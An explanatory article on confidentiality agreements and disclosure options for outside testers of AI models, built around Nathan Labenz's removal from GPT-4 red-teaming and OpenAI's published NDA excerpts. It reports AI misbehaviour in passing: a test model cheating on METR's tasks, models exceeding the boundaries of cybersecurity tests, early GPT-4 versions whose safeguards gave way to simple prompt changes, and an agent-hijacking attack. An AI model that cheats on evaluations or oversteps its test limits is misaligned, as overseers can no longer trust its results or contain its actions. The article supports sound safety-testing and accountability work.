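# Confidentiality and disclosure rules for outside testers of AI models

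## Who tests AI models from outside, and why secrecy is part of the job

Outside testers of AI models are people and organisations that examine a developer's models or safety practices without working for the developer. They look for dangerous abilities, such as help with building a weapon, and for safeguards that fail. Some of them test non-public models, which are models or versions that the company has not released. That access usually comes with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the tester from sharing specified information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies typically write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. A tester may therefore know something about a model that almost nobody outside the company knows, and be unsure whom to tell. The wrong choice can end the tester's work.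 In 2022, OpenAI removed one tester of GPT-4 after the tester asked others for advice.

Outside testing of AI models is a recent practice. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 before its release. In August 2024 it promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. A year later OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that American and British government institutes and several private laboratories had tested its o3 model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic hosted a METR team in its offices in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four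 outside organisations in November.

### Five kinds of tester

Many early testers were individual experts. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the people who tested GPT-4, including a Nairobi lawyer and a community-college writing teacher. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most interviewees earned about $100 an hour. Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, did this by connecting GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model proposed a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it.

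OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who received a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The panel members tested the model on their own biological scenarios and scored how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert. Individual experts can therefore see a model's answers, sometimes with the safeguards off, but may see little of the company's internal records. OpenAI's third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements.

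A contracted evaluation organisation has its own staff and test methods. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, updated answers to a risk questionnaire and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. Even with such extras, most organisations have only what *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access, which means they can send queries and read the outputs but cannot inspect the model's inner workings. Testers also have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

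Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access close to an employee's, though how close varies a good deal. They can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any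 substantive conversation.

Contracts also bind these assessors, and can stop them from sharing their work with colleagues. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both have such agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two security flaws in it. CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. This method worked in about half of attempts and could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate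 the user on other websites. Staff at these institutes are also public servants, so public law applies to them in addition to any agreement. The US Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn at work.

Independent researchers who use only released models need no special agreement. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products. These researchers see what customers see and are bound by the terms of service. The May 2023 version of OpenAI's *Enterprise agreement* barred business customers from reverse engineering the models. Researchers who want legal protection for security work may also have to accept some secrecy. In April 2023, OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* offered a safe harbour, which is a promise not to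 sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Under those rules, testers had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days.

Charnock and colleagues point out that testing only released models cannot catch a dangerous capability before release, and that the safeguards on a finished product can hide what the underlying model can do. Someone therefore has to test the model earlier, and developers attach conditions to that access.

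### What developers protect and what testers need to share

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

Dangerous outputs are the clearest case for secrecy. If a model has written usable instructions for making a pathogen, the transcript is hazardous, and so is the prompt that got past the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats they test for.

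Developers worry mostly that competitors will learn about their models' designs. Some testers can see a model's log-probabilities, the numbers that show how likely it rates each possible next word, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester can use them to work out the model's size and architecture. An evaluator who reviews several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that developers feared this during negotiations in October 2026. The parties discussed measures that included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work. Charnock and colleagues think leaks of proprietary information are unlikely and expect technical controls and contracts to contain most of the risk.

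Small slips can reveal a model's capabilities and release plans. A competitor who learns that a strong model is already in testing can adjust its own launch. At METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know what a non-public model can do, when the tests take place and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even in conversations where everyone knows what it stands for. METR's policy warns staff about calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays and about forecasting on public prediction markets. It also warns against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because a listener can learn a good deal by elimination.

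A leak of customer data would expose the company's users most, and Anthropic does not share this data even with METR's embedded team. Attackers can also target the testers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Secrecy makes a tester's verdict hard for anyone else to check if the evidence behind it isn't shared. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" companies is premature. On that view, testers need to share what the model did and under what conditions, how much access and time they had, and what the company held back.

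The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Developers closely guard their training methods, for example, but Cotra notes that without knowing how a company trained a model, it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect good behaviour or practice at passing the tests.

The usual compromise is redaction, which means removing specific passages from a report before publication. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and concluded that the cuts in the public version were justified on balance. Readers still couldn't check this for themselves, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive full audit reports, while everyone else receives summaries or redacted versions.

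### Five things a tester can do with a finding

Suppose a biologist is testing an unreleased model under an NDA and finds that it guides a novice step by step through growing a dangerous pathogen. The biologist reports this to their contact at the company, who replies only with thanks. The biologist now has several options, which differ in who learns of the finding, why they are told and what could go wrong.

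| Act | Audience | Purpose | Main possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A trusted person outside the testing arrangement, in private | Advice on how serious the finding is and what to do | The adviser passes it on |
| Escalation | Someone with more authority inside the company, such as a director | A decision, for instance to delay release | Lost time if nobody acts |
| Reporting to an authority | A regulator or other public body | Investigation or enforcement | Damage to the company if the report is wrong; retaliation against the tester |
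| Warning an affected party | Those whom the flaw could hurt, or who could block the harm | Protection | More people know of the weakness before a fix exists |
| Publishing | Everyone | Public scrutiny | Misuse by readers, with no way to take the information back |

The biologist might ask a virologist whether the model's instructions would work and whether a novice could have found them in a textbook. The virologist may not need to know which company made the model or what prompt produced the answer. The harm the conversation could do depends largely on how much the biologist reveals. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published forbid disclosure "to others" and contain no exception for private advice.

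Escalation exposes the least information, because the biologist writes to a member of the company's board and no secret leaves the company. Confidentiality therefore doesn't seem to be a reason to forbid it, although a company may prefer testers to go through the staff who run the programme. Escalation only helps if the board member is willing to act.

The biologist could report the matter to an authority, which may be able to compel an answer. Doing so against the company's wishes or outside its usual channels is whistleblowing. The authority may need the full transcript, which a virologist giving informal advice probably would not. The authority may also have a legal duty to keep the material confidential, so reporting to it need not spread the instructions further.

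A warning to an affected party has a narrower purpose. Some companies make DNA to order and screen requests for dangerous sequences. If the model's answers show how to get an order past that screening, those companies would need to know about the gap so they could tighten their checks before the release, but they wouldn't need most of the other findings. In software security, an orderly version of this is called coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed time. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. Private notice is the default, but OpenAI reserves the right to inform third parties or the public without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances.

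A published finding reaches people who could misuse it as well as those who should know about it. The biologist can reduce the danger by describing what the model did and leaving out the instructions. White's discovery reached the public in roughly that form. OpenAI received the testers' findings first and used them to change GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. White described the episode to the *Financial Times* the following month, and Murgia's article did not name the compound.

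## The GPT-4 tester removed after consulting others

Nathan Labenz co-founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 and came to doubt that OpenAI could control it. When OpenAI staff would not tell him their plans, he asked a few friends in AI safety for advice, and they told him to speak to a member of OpenAI's board. He did, and OpenAI ended his part in the testing soon afterwards.

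Nearly all the evidence comes from Labenz himself. He first told the full story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He thought it might help people understand the board's decision, and he told it in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. The following month, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, replayed about an hour of the recording on its own podcast and published a transcript. Labenz went over the events again in August 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Karl Koch, whose organisation supports AI company insiders who have concerns.

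Murgia lists Labenz among the GPT-4 testers whom the *Financial Times* interviewed, which supports his claim to have been on the red team. The only source for his removal is his own account. Neither OpenAI nor the director, whom Labenz has never named, appears to have commented publicly on it.

### From customer to red-teamer

Waymark was a paying customer of OpenAI, and Labenz had a good record of giving feedback on OpenAI's models. In late August 2022, OpenAI gave the company preview access to a new model under a code name. In the invitation, OpenAI encouraged customers to look beyond their existing uses. Labenz had recently handed the chief executive job to a colleague, so he was free to put everything else aside.

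An OpenAI employee interviewed Labenz about the preview and asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. Labenz replied that he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. He felt the staff had not grasped what they had built, although they had reason to be cautious because earlier models they thought were important had failed to catch on. He asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join, and the staff invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

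According to the essay, the red team had about 30 people, half of them active, and most had little skill in prompting a model. Labenz says OpenAI staff gave them little guidance or feedback. He worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay, and for a time wrote about half of the posts in the channel. The testers Murgia interviewed each spent at most 40 hours in total. Labenz later estimated that he did a fifth of all the red-teaming of GPT-4 and that only METR did more.

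Many of the other testers who spoke to Murgia called OpenAI's safety assessment rigorous, and several who tested the model for security risks found that its answers became considerably safer over time. But Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023) that this kind of testing needed to go further. Labenz saw only the early part of the six-month exercise, which may partly explain why his impression was worse than that of other testers.

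### A safety version that failed simple tests

Labenz first tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4. In one conversation it named people in the AI field as targets for assassination. Staff assured him they would not release the model in that form.

Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version with "safety" in its name and told the testers to expect it to refuse all unsafe categories of request. Labenz found that it refused the most blunt requests but complied after small changes that took minutes to think of. When he reported this, a staff member could not reproduce the problem and asked whether he was using the right version, so he sent screenshots. The exchange worried him because the staff did not seem to know how their own model behaved.

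He told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's release because he expected the benefits to far outweigh the harm, and he thought the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. But he warned that the next generation might be too dangerous to release because, as far as he could see, the models were improving much faster than OpenAI's methods for controlling them.

He therefore asked whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release, and what the company would do if it could not control a more powerful model. He said he did not need to know how OpenAI had trained GPT-4 or how large it was, only whether the company had a reasonable plan. The staff were friendly, thanked him for his feedback, and told him they had a plan but couldn't share it.

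Labenz said they had put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt obliged to tell someone more senior. As he remembers it, they neither approved nor objected, and in effect told him to do what he had to do.

### The friends and the director

Labenz could not think of a regulator who would understand the problem, and he did not know which journalist to trust, so he spoke to a few people he knew or could reach in AI safety. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, he describes them as leading thinkers in the field, some in positions of influence. He hoped they might know more about OpenAI's plans than he did and could give him a reason to relax.

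Labenz's friends had heard only rumours about GPT-4, and he gave them a reliable and quite precise description. OpenAI had told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Labenz admits that he "kind of skirted that rule" by typing in individual benchmark questions by hand, which let him compare GPT-4 with published results for other models. He doesn't mention giving his friends any transcripts or access to the model, but they still learned roughly how capable an unreleased model was, which a competitor would have wanted to know.

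The friends shared his concern and advised him to go to the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. They said the board included serious people who were committed to safety and would listen, and that he did not need to go outside the company yet. He asked for an introduction to a director and got one.

Labenz expected the director to know GPT-4 about as well as he did. The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but had never used it. Labenz urged the director to try it at once and to look into whether OpenAI's control over its models was falling behind their abilities. The director thanked him and promised to investigate.

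Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She was not speaking about Labenz's case, but her remark makes it easier to believe that a director had not tried GPT-4.

### The call and the note

One of the people Labenz consulted, a fellow member of the red team, told OpenAI about the conversation. Soon after Labenz spoke to the director, the staff who ran the red team asked him to join a video call. They said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI and that they were removing him from the programme.

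Labenz told the staff that he had acted responsibly. He said he had talked to a few trusted people, who had directed him to a board member, and had not gone to the media or posted anything online. He also reminded the staff that he had warned them of his position. They replied that his reasons were between him and God, but that he was out of the programme.

In 2025 Labenz described an exchange that he had left out of his 2023 accounts of the call. He had started to help METR with its separate tests of GPT-4, and he asked whether OpenAI would try to stop him. The staff said that they could not really control this, because METR had access as an organisation, but that when they decided whether to renew that access, they would consider whom METR worked with and whether those people could be trusted. Labenz took this as a threat to METR. In 2026, drawing on his time as a GPT-4 tester, he argued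 in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* that the leaders of evaluation organisations must above all stay on good terms with developers, so that they are invited back.

The director, meanwhile, had asked OpenAI staff about Labenz's concerns. According to the essay, they answered that he was not to be trusted. The director then wrote to thank Labenz for his feedback, said they had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions", and told him they would handle the matter internally from then on. Labenz says the note also gave him some reassurance that the director would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely, but he heard nothing more. The director had therefore judged his reliability at least partly on the word of the people whose work he had criticised.

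### The informant's fear and Labenz's defence

Labenz says he later worked out who had reported him, and he doesn't accuse that person of malice. He is guessing at the motive, but he believes the other tester feared that if more people learned such powerful systems were possible, developers would race to build them and safety would suffer. On that view, even a discreet conversation with trustworthy people does some harm, because each of them learns what can be built.

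The fear was reasonable in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when far fewer people were paying attention to AI. Labenz has said he took the same risk seriously when he considered going to the press. But a few weeks later OpenAI itself drew the world's attention to AI by releasing ChatGPT. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Labenz for 80,000 Hours, noted that the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did a lot to raise spending on more capable AI. A few private conversations probably added very little to that spending.

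OpenAI had a more ordinary reason to object, though it has not publicly given one. Labenz was describing its most important unreleased product to influential people in the field, and the company could not check what he had told them or whom they would tell. He had also said that he might take his concerns further. To OpenAI's staff, a tester who had already consulted several outsiders could well have seemed about to go public.

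Labenz defends his conduct by saying that he took one careful step at a time. He raised his concerns with the staff, asked for advice in private when they would not answer, and then went to someone whose job was to oversee the company. He also thinks his friends did OpenAI a favour, because if he had decided alone he might have gone to the press, which he believes would have been a mistake. In the Cognitive Revolution interview with Koch, he said he had to fight off daydreams in which he went public and became the hero of a newspaper story.

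After his removal, Labenz again considered approaching a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Koch told him that removing a tester who cares enough to raise concerns is a strange sign about a company's culture. Labenz has left open whether the removal was retaliation.

### How well his accounts agree

The essay and the podcast present the events in the same order and differ mostly in small ways. Several details were different when he told the story again in 2025.

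| Point | Essay, November 2023 | Podcast, November 2023 | Podcast, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the red team | About 30 | "Small" | Perhaps two dozen |
| The safety version | Failed a basic test | Refused the plain request, then failed after a simple change | Very easy to break |
| Warning to staff | He felt a duty to inform more senior decision makers | He had to tell "someone beyond you", and had not decided whether inside or outside OpenAI | He would go to the board |
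| Who suggested the board | The friends he consulted | "Basically everybody" he consulted | One friend |
| Reason for removal | Talking to people outside OpenAI | Talking to "some people", which was not appropriate | Talking to people outside OpenAI |

The warning to staff matters most. If Labenz told them he was going to the board, they could have objected but did not. If he said only that he would tell someone, possibly outside the company, they had more reason to be alarmed when they heard about his conversations. The 2023 version is probably safer to rely on because it is closer to the events and less favourable to him.

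Labenz recalls the director saying that they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it. This is the best-known detail of the story, and it rests on his memory. He told his podcast audience that the remark felt tattooed on his brain, but that he had recalled it so often that the memory might be a little corrupted. His descriptions of the call are paraphrases too. The director's note was a written message, so anyone who still has it could check whether it used the word "indiscretions".

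In an earlier account, he did not mention that OpenAI had removed him. In March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that he had sent reports to the staff he worked with and to "some broader leadership at OpenAI", and that "eventually the program wound down".

Labenz later told 80,000 Hours that he had never found the right moment to tell the full story, because it would have come across as an attack on OpenAI however carefully he told it. So for eight months, listeners had a misleading picture of how his part in the testing had ended.

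### What Labenz and OpenAI said afterwards

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a few weeks after Labenz was removed as a tester. It used GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4. Labenz tried his old prompts on it the first day. Users soon found many ways around ChatGPT's safeguards, but he found it much harder to break than the safety version he had tested. He concluded that OpenAI was trying out its safety methods on a less powerful model first. He emailed the staff to say how glad he was, and they replied that there was a lot more to come.

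His opinion of the company kept improving. He gave OpenAI credit for holding GPT-4 back for about six months after its initial training, for Microsoft's research on the model's abilities, and for a joint commitment with other developers to independent testing. During the red-teaming he had feared that OpenAI's safety work might be negligent. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that it was "certainly not negligent" and was pretty good, though he did not know whether it would be adequate. He said he had seen only a narrow slice of the work, and that OpenAI had designed the programme that way. The staff's refusal to answer questions had left him with a much worse impression than was warranted.

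He withdrew only some of his criticism. As a tester he had reported that GPT-4 would help with a targeted phishing scam, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to extract personal information. He tried the same prompt on each new version and reported the problem each time. Only the version released in November 2023 refused the prompt, and a slightly subtler one still worked. He did not describe the weakness publicly until that month, partly to avoid encouraging criminals and partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

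Labenz also wrote to OpenAI about how it treated testers. He argued that people who see alarming behaviour and hear nothing about the company's plans will suffer, and that some may become radicalised. He added that if OpenAI disliked him consulting a few expert friends, it was taking an unnecessary risk by telling testers so little. OpenAI replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would be "doing some things differently". He said his conversations with the company went better after it removed him.

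Labenz saw some of the changes when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Testers could now run automated tests, whereas his group had typed everything by hand under tight usage limits. METR and, he believed, Apollo Research could read the model's reasoning, and METR could combine its own observations with information from OpenAI. He called this substantial progress. Much of what he had complained about in 2022 was how little information his group had, and these testers had far more.

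### Was there a rule, and did he break it?

Labenz says that OpenAI did not ask him to sign an NDA when he joined the red team, which he attributes to sloppiness. There was some debate over whether an effective NDA was in place anyway. It might have come from the agreement that gave Waymark its preview, since he first used the model as a customer, but he has not said so. He concedes that he knew OpenAI did not want him to talk about GPT-4, so he can't easily claim that the company's displeasure surprised him. It is still unclear whether the rule covered private advice. By his account, he told staff that he would take his concerns further, and they missed an obvious opportunity to tell him whether it did.

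It is also unclear whether Labenz had another channel. As he understood it, the staff he dealt with had been told to accept reports and share nothing. He says he also sent reports to some of OpenAI's broader leadership, but he doesn't mention any set procedure for testers to appeal to someone above those staff. He needed his friends' help both to think of going to the board and to reach it. Labenz believes that a confidential advice service like the one Koch's organisation now runs would have let him check his concerns without giving OpenAI the reason it cited for removing him. Whether that reason was good enough depends on what testers may fairly expect before they lose access.

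Telling the director was hardly a disclosure, because directors oversee the company and this one could apparently have used GPT-4 at any time. The reason Labenz remembers from the call concerned outsiders, and the friends were outsiders. If OpenAI had given testers a way to write to the board, he could have raised the same concerns without telling the friends about the model. He suspects that OpenAI might still have removed him for bypassing its staff, in which case it would have been protecting its chain of command rather than its secrets.

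## What testers agree to keep secret

Labenz says he never signed an NDA for the GPT-4 tests, so nobody can check his conduct against a written rule. OpenAI's outside assessors now sign one. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with people and organisations that assess its models before release. The excerpts show what a tester promises to keep secret and, in some cases, for how long.

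OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one agreement. Some passages use the term "Supplier" for the tester. Another uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", and begins by limiting duties set out in text that OpenAI did not reproduce. The supplier and researcher terms differ on important points, including whether secrecy ever ends, so a tester who has signed one set can't rely on an exception that appears only in the other.

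### What counts as confidential

The supplier terms cover any information about OpenAI that the tester receives or can access while doing the work. This includes information about the company's finances, customers, products, programming techniques and research. OpenAI does not have to mark information as secret, so a launch date that an employee mentions on a call would be covered.

The tester's own "work product" is confidential too. The excerpts do not define the term, but it presumably includes prompts, scores, transcripts and reports. If a biologist writes 100 questions about viruses for the project and records the model's answers, both the questions and the answers are confidential. The biologist may not own them either. Under a clause on publication, the tester "retains" the right to use the work in research or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work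 under some contracts.

The supplier terms also make the contract confidential, so a tester who is unsure whether it allows a conversation can't show it to a more experienced friend. OpenAI eased this problem by publishing the excerpts, because testers can now presumably discuss the published wording with anyone.

The publication clause also covers non-public models and everything they produce. It includes "versions and snapshots"; a snapshot is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development. OpenAI may release a model under a familiar name but never release many of its earlier snapshots. A version counts as public only if the public has it on the date the tester proposes to publish. A preview for selected customers, like the one through which Labenz first used GPT-4, would probably not count as a public release.

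### The ban on telling others

Suppliers must hold all this in strict confidence, not disclose it "to others", and use it only for their work for OpenAI. A researcher who discovers a new kind of deception in an unreleased model could therefore break the contract even without telling anyone about it, for instance by using the discovery to design a test for a competitor's model.

"Others" presumably does not include colleagues on the same project. *Supplier security measures*, OpenAI's general rules for companies that work for it, requires suppliers to hold their staff to matching confidentiality duties. The rules also call for background checks and yearly training.

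Testing organisations also add their own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover METR's funding and its relationships with developers as well as models. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They may compare METR's published results, but should not say in conversation that no company has anything close to a certain ability. If staff commented freely, a listener could work out what they had seen in unreleased models. Such remarks would be useful to people who want to know how advanced AI is, and METR's staff are unusually well placed to make them.

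Some of what testers hold back is fairly minor. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts from its public report on GPT-5 included the exact wording of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

### Written approval before publication

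Suppliers may use their work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. A lack of reply from OpenAI does not count as approval. The excerpts include no deadline for OpenAI to respond and no list of grounds for refusal.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check can catch mistakes, but it also gives the company influence over findings that aren't confidential. For example, if a tester concludes that a safeguard is weak and OpenAI thinks the test was unfair, OpenAI could call the finding inaccurate and withhold approval.

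For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

That right could have covered much of the report. METR's main measurement had failed because the model cheated so often that estimates of the tasks it could handle ranged from about 11 hours long to more than 270. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It also used OpenAI's records of internal incidents to judge how well the company would detect dangerous behaviour. METR asked readers not to treat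 the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Exceptions, the two-year limit and court orders

Under both sets of terms, testers don't have to keep information secret if it is public through no fault of theirs, if they already had it, or if someone else was free to pass it on. The researcher terms also exempt information developed independently by people without access to OpenAI's secrets. Testers need evidence to use these exceptions. For example, a biologist who brings old test questions to the project should be able to show that the questions existed before it began.

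The exception for public information is narrow. If a newspaper reports a rumour that a new model can design toxins, a tester can repeat the report, but confirming the rumour would reveal something new, as Labenz did when he described GPT-4 to his friends.

Under the researcher terms, testers must keep each piece of information secret for two years after it is disclosed, regardless of when the model launches or the contract ends. It is unclear from the excerpts when OpenAI "discloses" a result that the tester produced, but the most natural reading seems to be the day the tester obtained it from the model.

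The two-year limit does not apply to trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Roughly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method could easily qualify years later, but it is less clear that a transcript of an old model giving bad medical advice would. The excerpts do not establish who decides what qualifies, so a cautious tester would probably ask OpenAI first.

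If a model launches within months, as GPT-4 did, a tester who waits for the two-year limit to pass can't warn the public about a danger until long after people have started using the model.

The researcher terms allow disclosures that a law or court order *requires*, but the tester must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment for it and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would help a tester who is ordered by a court to hand over test results, but not obviously one who contacts a regulator unprompted, although some laws protect certain reports regardless of the contract. The supplier excerpts contain no exception for legally required disclosures, but a private contract does not normally excuse anyone from obeying a court.

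### An example with two versions of a model

Suppose a chemist tests an early version of a new OpenAI model in January 2026 with 100 requests for help making toxic substances, and it gives usable help with 40 of them. In March the chemist repeats the test on a later version, which helps with 10. OpenAI releases the later version in April and never releases the early one. In May the chemist repeats the test on the public model as an ordinary customer, and it again helps with 10.

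| Result | Before the April launch | After the launch | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, January: 40 of 100 | Needs written approval | Needs written approval | Supplier terms: still needs approval. Researcher terms: free from January 2028, unless it is a trade secret |
| Later version, March: 10 of 100 | Needs written approval | Supplier terms: needs approval. Researcher terms: arguably free to publish in noncommercial research | Supplier terms: still needs approval. Researcher terms: free from March 2028, unless it is a trade secret |
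| Public model, May: 10 of 100 | No result yet | Free to publish | Free to publish |

The March result is the hardest to classify. Under the researcher terms, testers may disclose results from a version that OpenAI "has made" generally available, but the terms don't specify when the tester must have obtained the results. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of developers, however, OpenAI answered that testers could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the deployed model, and that they needed approval to publish results from the red-teaming period. METR interprets its own agreement more generously, as letting it freely publish any part of an evaluation that depends only on information that has since become public. The chemist can avoid this uncertainty by repeating the test in May and publishing the new result.

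The chemist still can't publish the comparison, because it depends on a version the public never had. The fall from 40 to 10 may be the most useful finding, since it suggests that OpenAI's safeguards improved. If the released model were instead more dangerous than the early one, the chemist would need OpenAI's approval to publish that finding.

Some of the most worrying results come from versions that companies never intend to release, such as helpful-only models, which lack the public model's safeguards. The helpful-only version remains non-public even after the finished product is on sale. A chemist who got 95 dangerous answers from that version and 10 from the public model could publish the 10 after launch, but would need permission to reveal the 95. Without that permission, readers would know how often the safeguards failed in this test but not how many dangerous answers they prevented.

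The researcher terms allow disclosure of information from the released model in a research publication, but they do not clearly allow a private conversation about it with an adviser before the paper comes out. A cautious chemist might therefore have to publish a result before discussing it with a friend, even though a private conversation would usually do less harm.

### Whom may a tester talk to?

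The published excerpts list no adviser, lawyer, regulator or emergency contact with whom a tester may speak in confidence. The full contracts may list some, because the excerpts are incomplete. OpenAI marked a cut at the start of the publication clause, and the researcher passage begins in the middle of an agreement. Many commercial NDAs let each side share information with lawyers and other professional advisers who accept the same confidentiality duties.

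The researcher terms also suggest that advisers may sometimes have access to OpenAI's information. The exception for independent development applies to work by employees, consultants and "advisors" who have had no such access. The drafters would have had little reason to specify this if advisers could never have access. This evidence is weak because lawyers often copy such lists from standard forms, and it doesn't show whether a tester could add an adviser in the middle of a project.

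A tester who had only the published wording would have good reason to think it forbade Labenz's talks with his friends, because "others" seems to include them. The excerpts do not mention directors or give testers a way to reach the board.

The supplier wording doesn't mention emergencies either. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. If a model gets out of a test and into a stranger's computer, the tester may need to warn the stranger within hours. Under the supplier wording, the model's actions are confidential information and the stranger is one of the "others". The full contracts may cover this situation, and a tester should find out whether they do before the test begins.

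### From METR's first tests to later terms

METR, then part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under NDA. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect a decision to release a model. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released.

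The public learned of these limits from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, but OpenAI chose what to publish. Some people still took METR for an auditor. METR rejected that label and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations.

By late 2025, METR was publishing its own reports on OpenAI's models and explaining the conditions at the top. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice about METR's NDA and OpenAI's review as the later GPT-5.6 Sol report. OpenAI still controlled non-public information, but readers could now take that into account. In its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR went further and assured readers that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not cut anything else important to its conclusions.

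Anthropic's terms seem broadly similar to OpenAI's, though less of their wording is public. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares how eight developers handled outside tests. Anthropic let testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 publish their own findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them, and it also wrote its own summary of the main results. The comparison does not include contract language, so it does not show how long testers must keep information secret or whether they may consult anyone.

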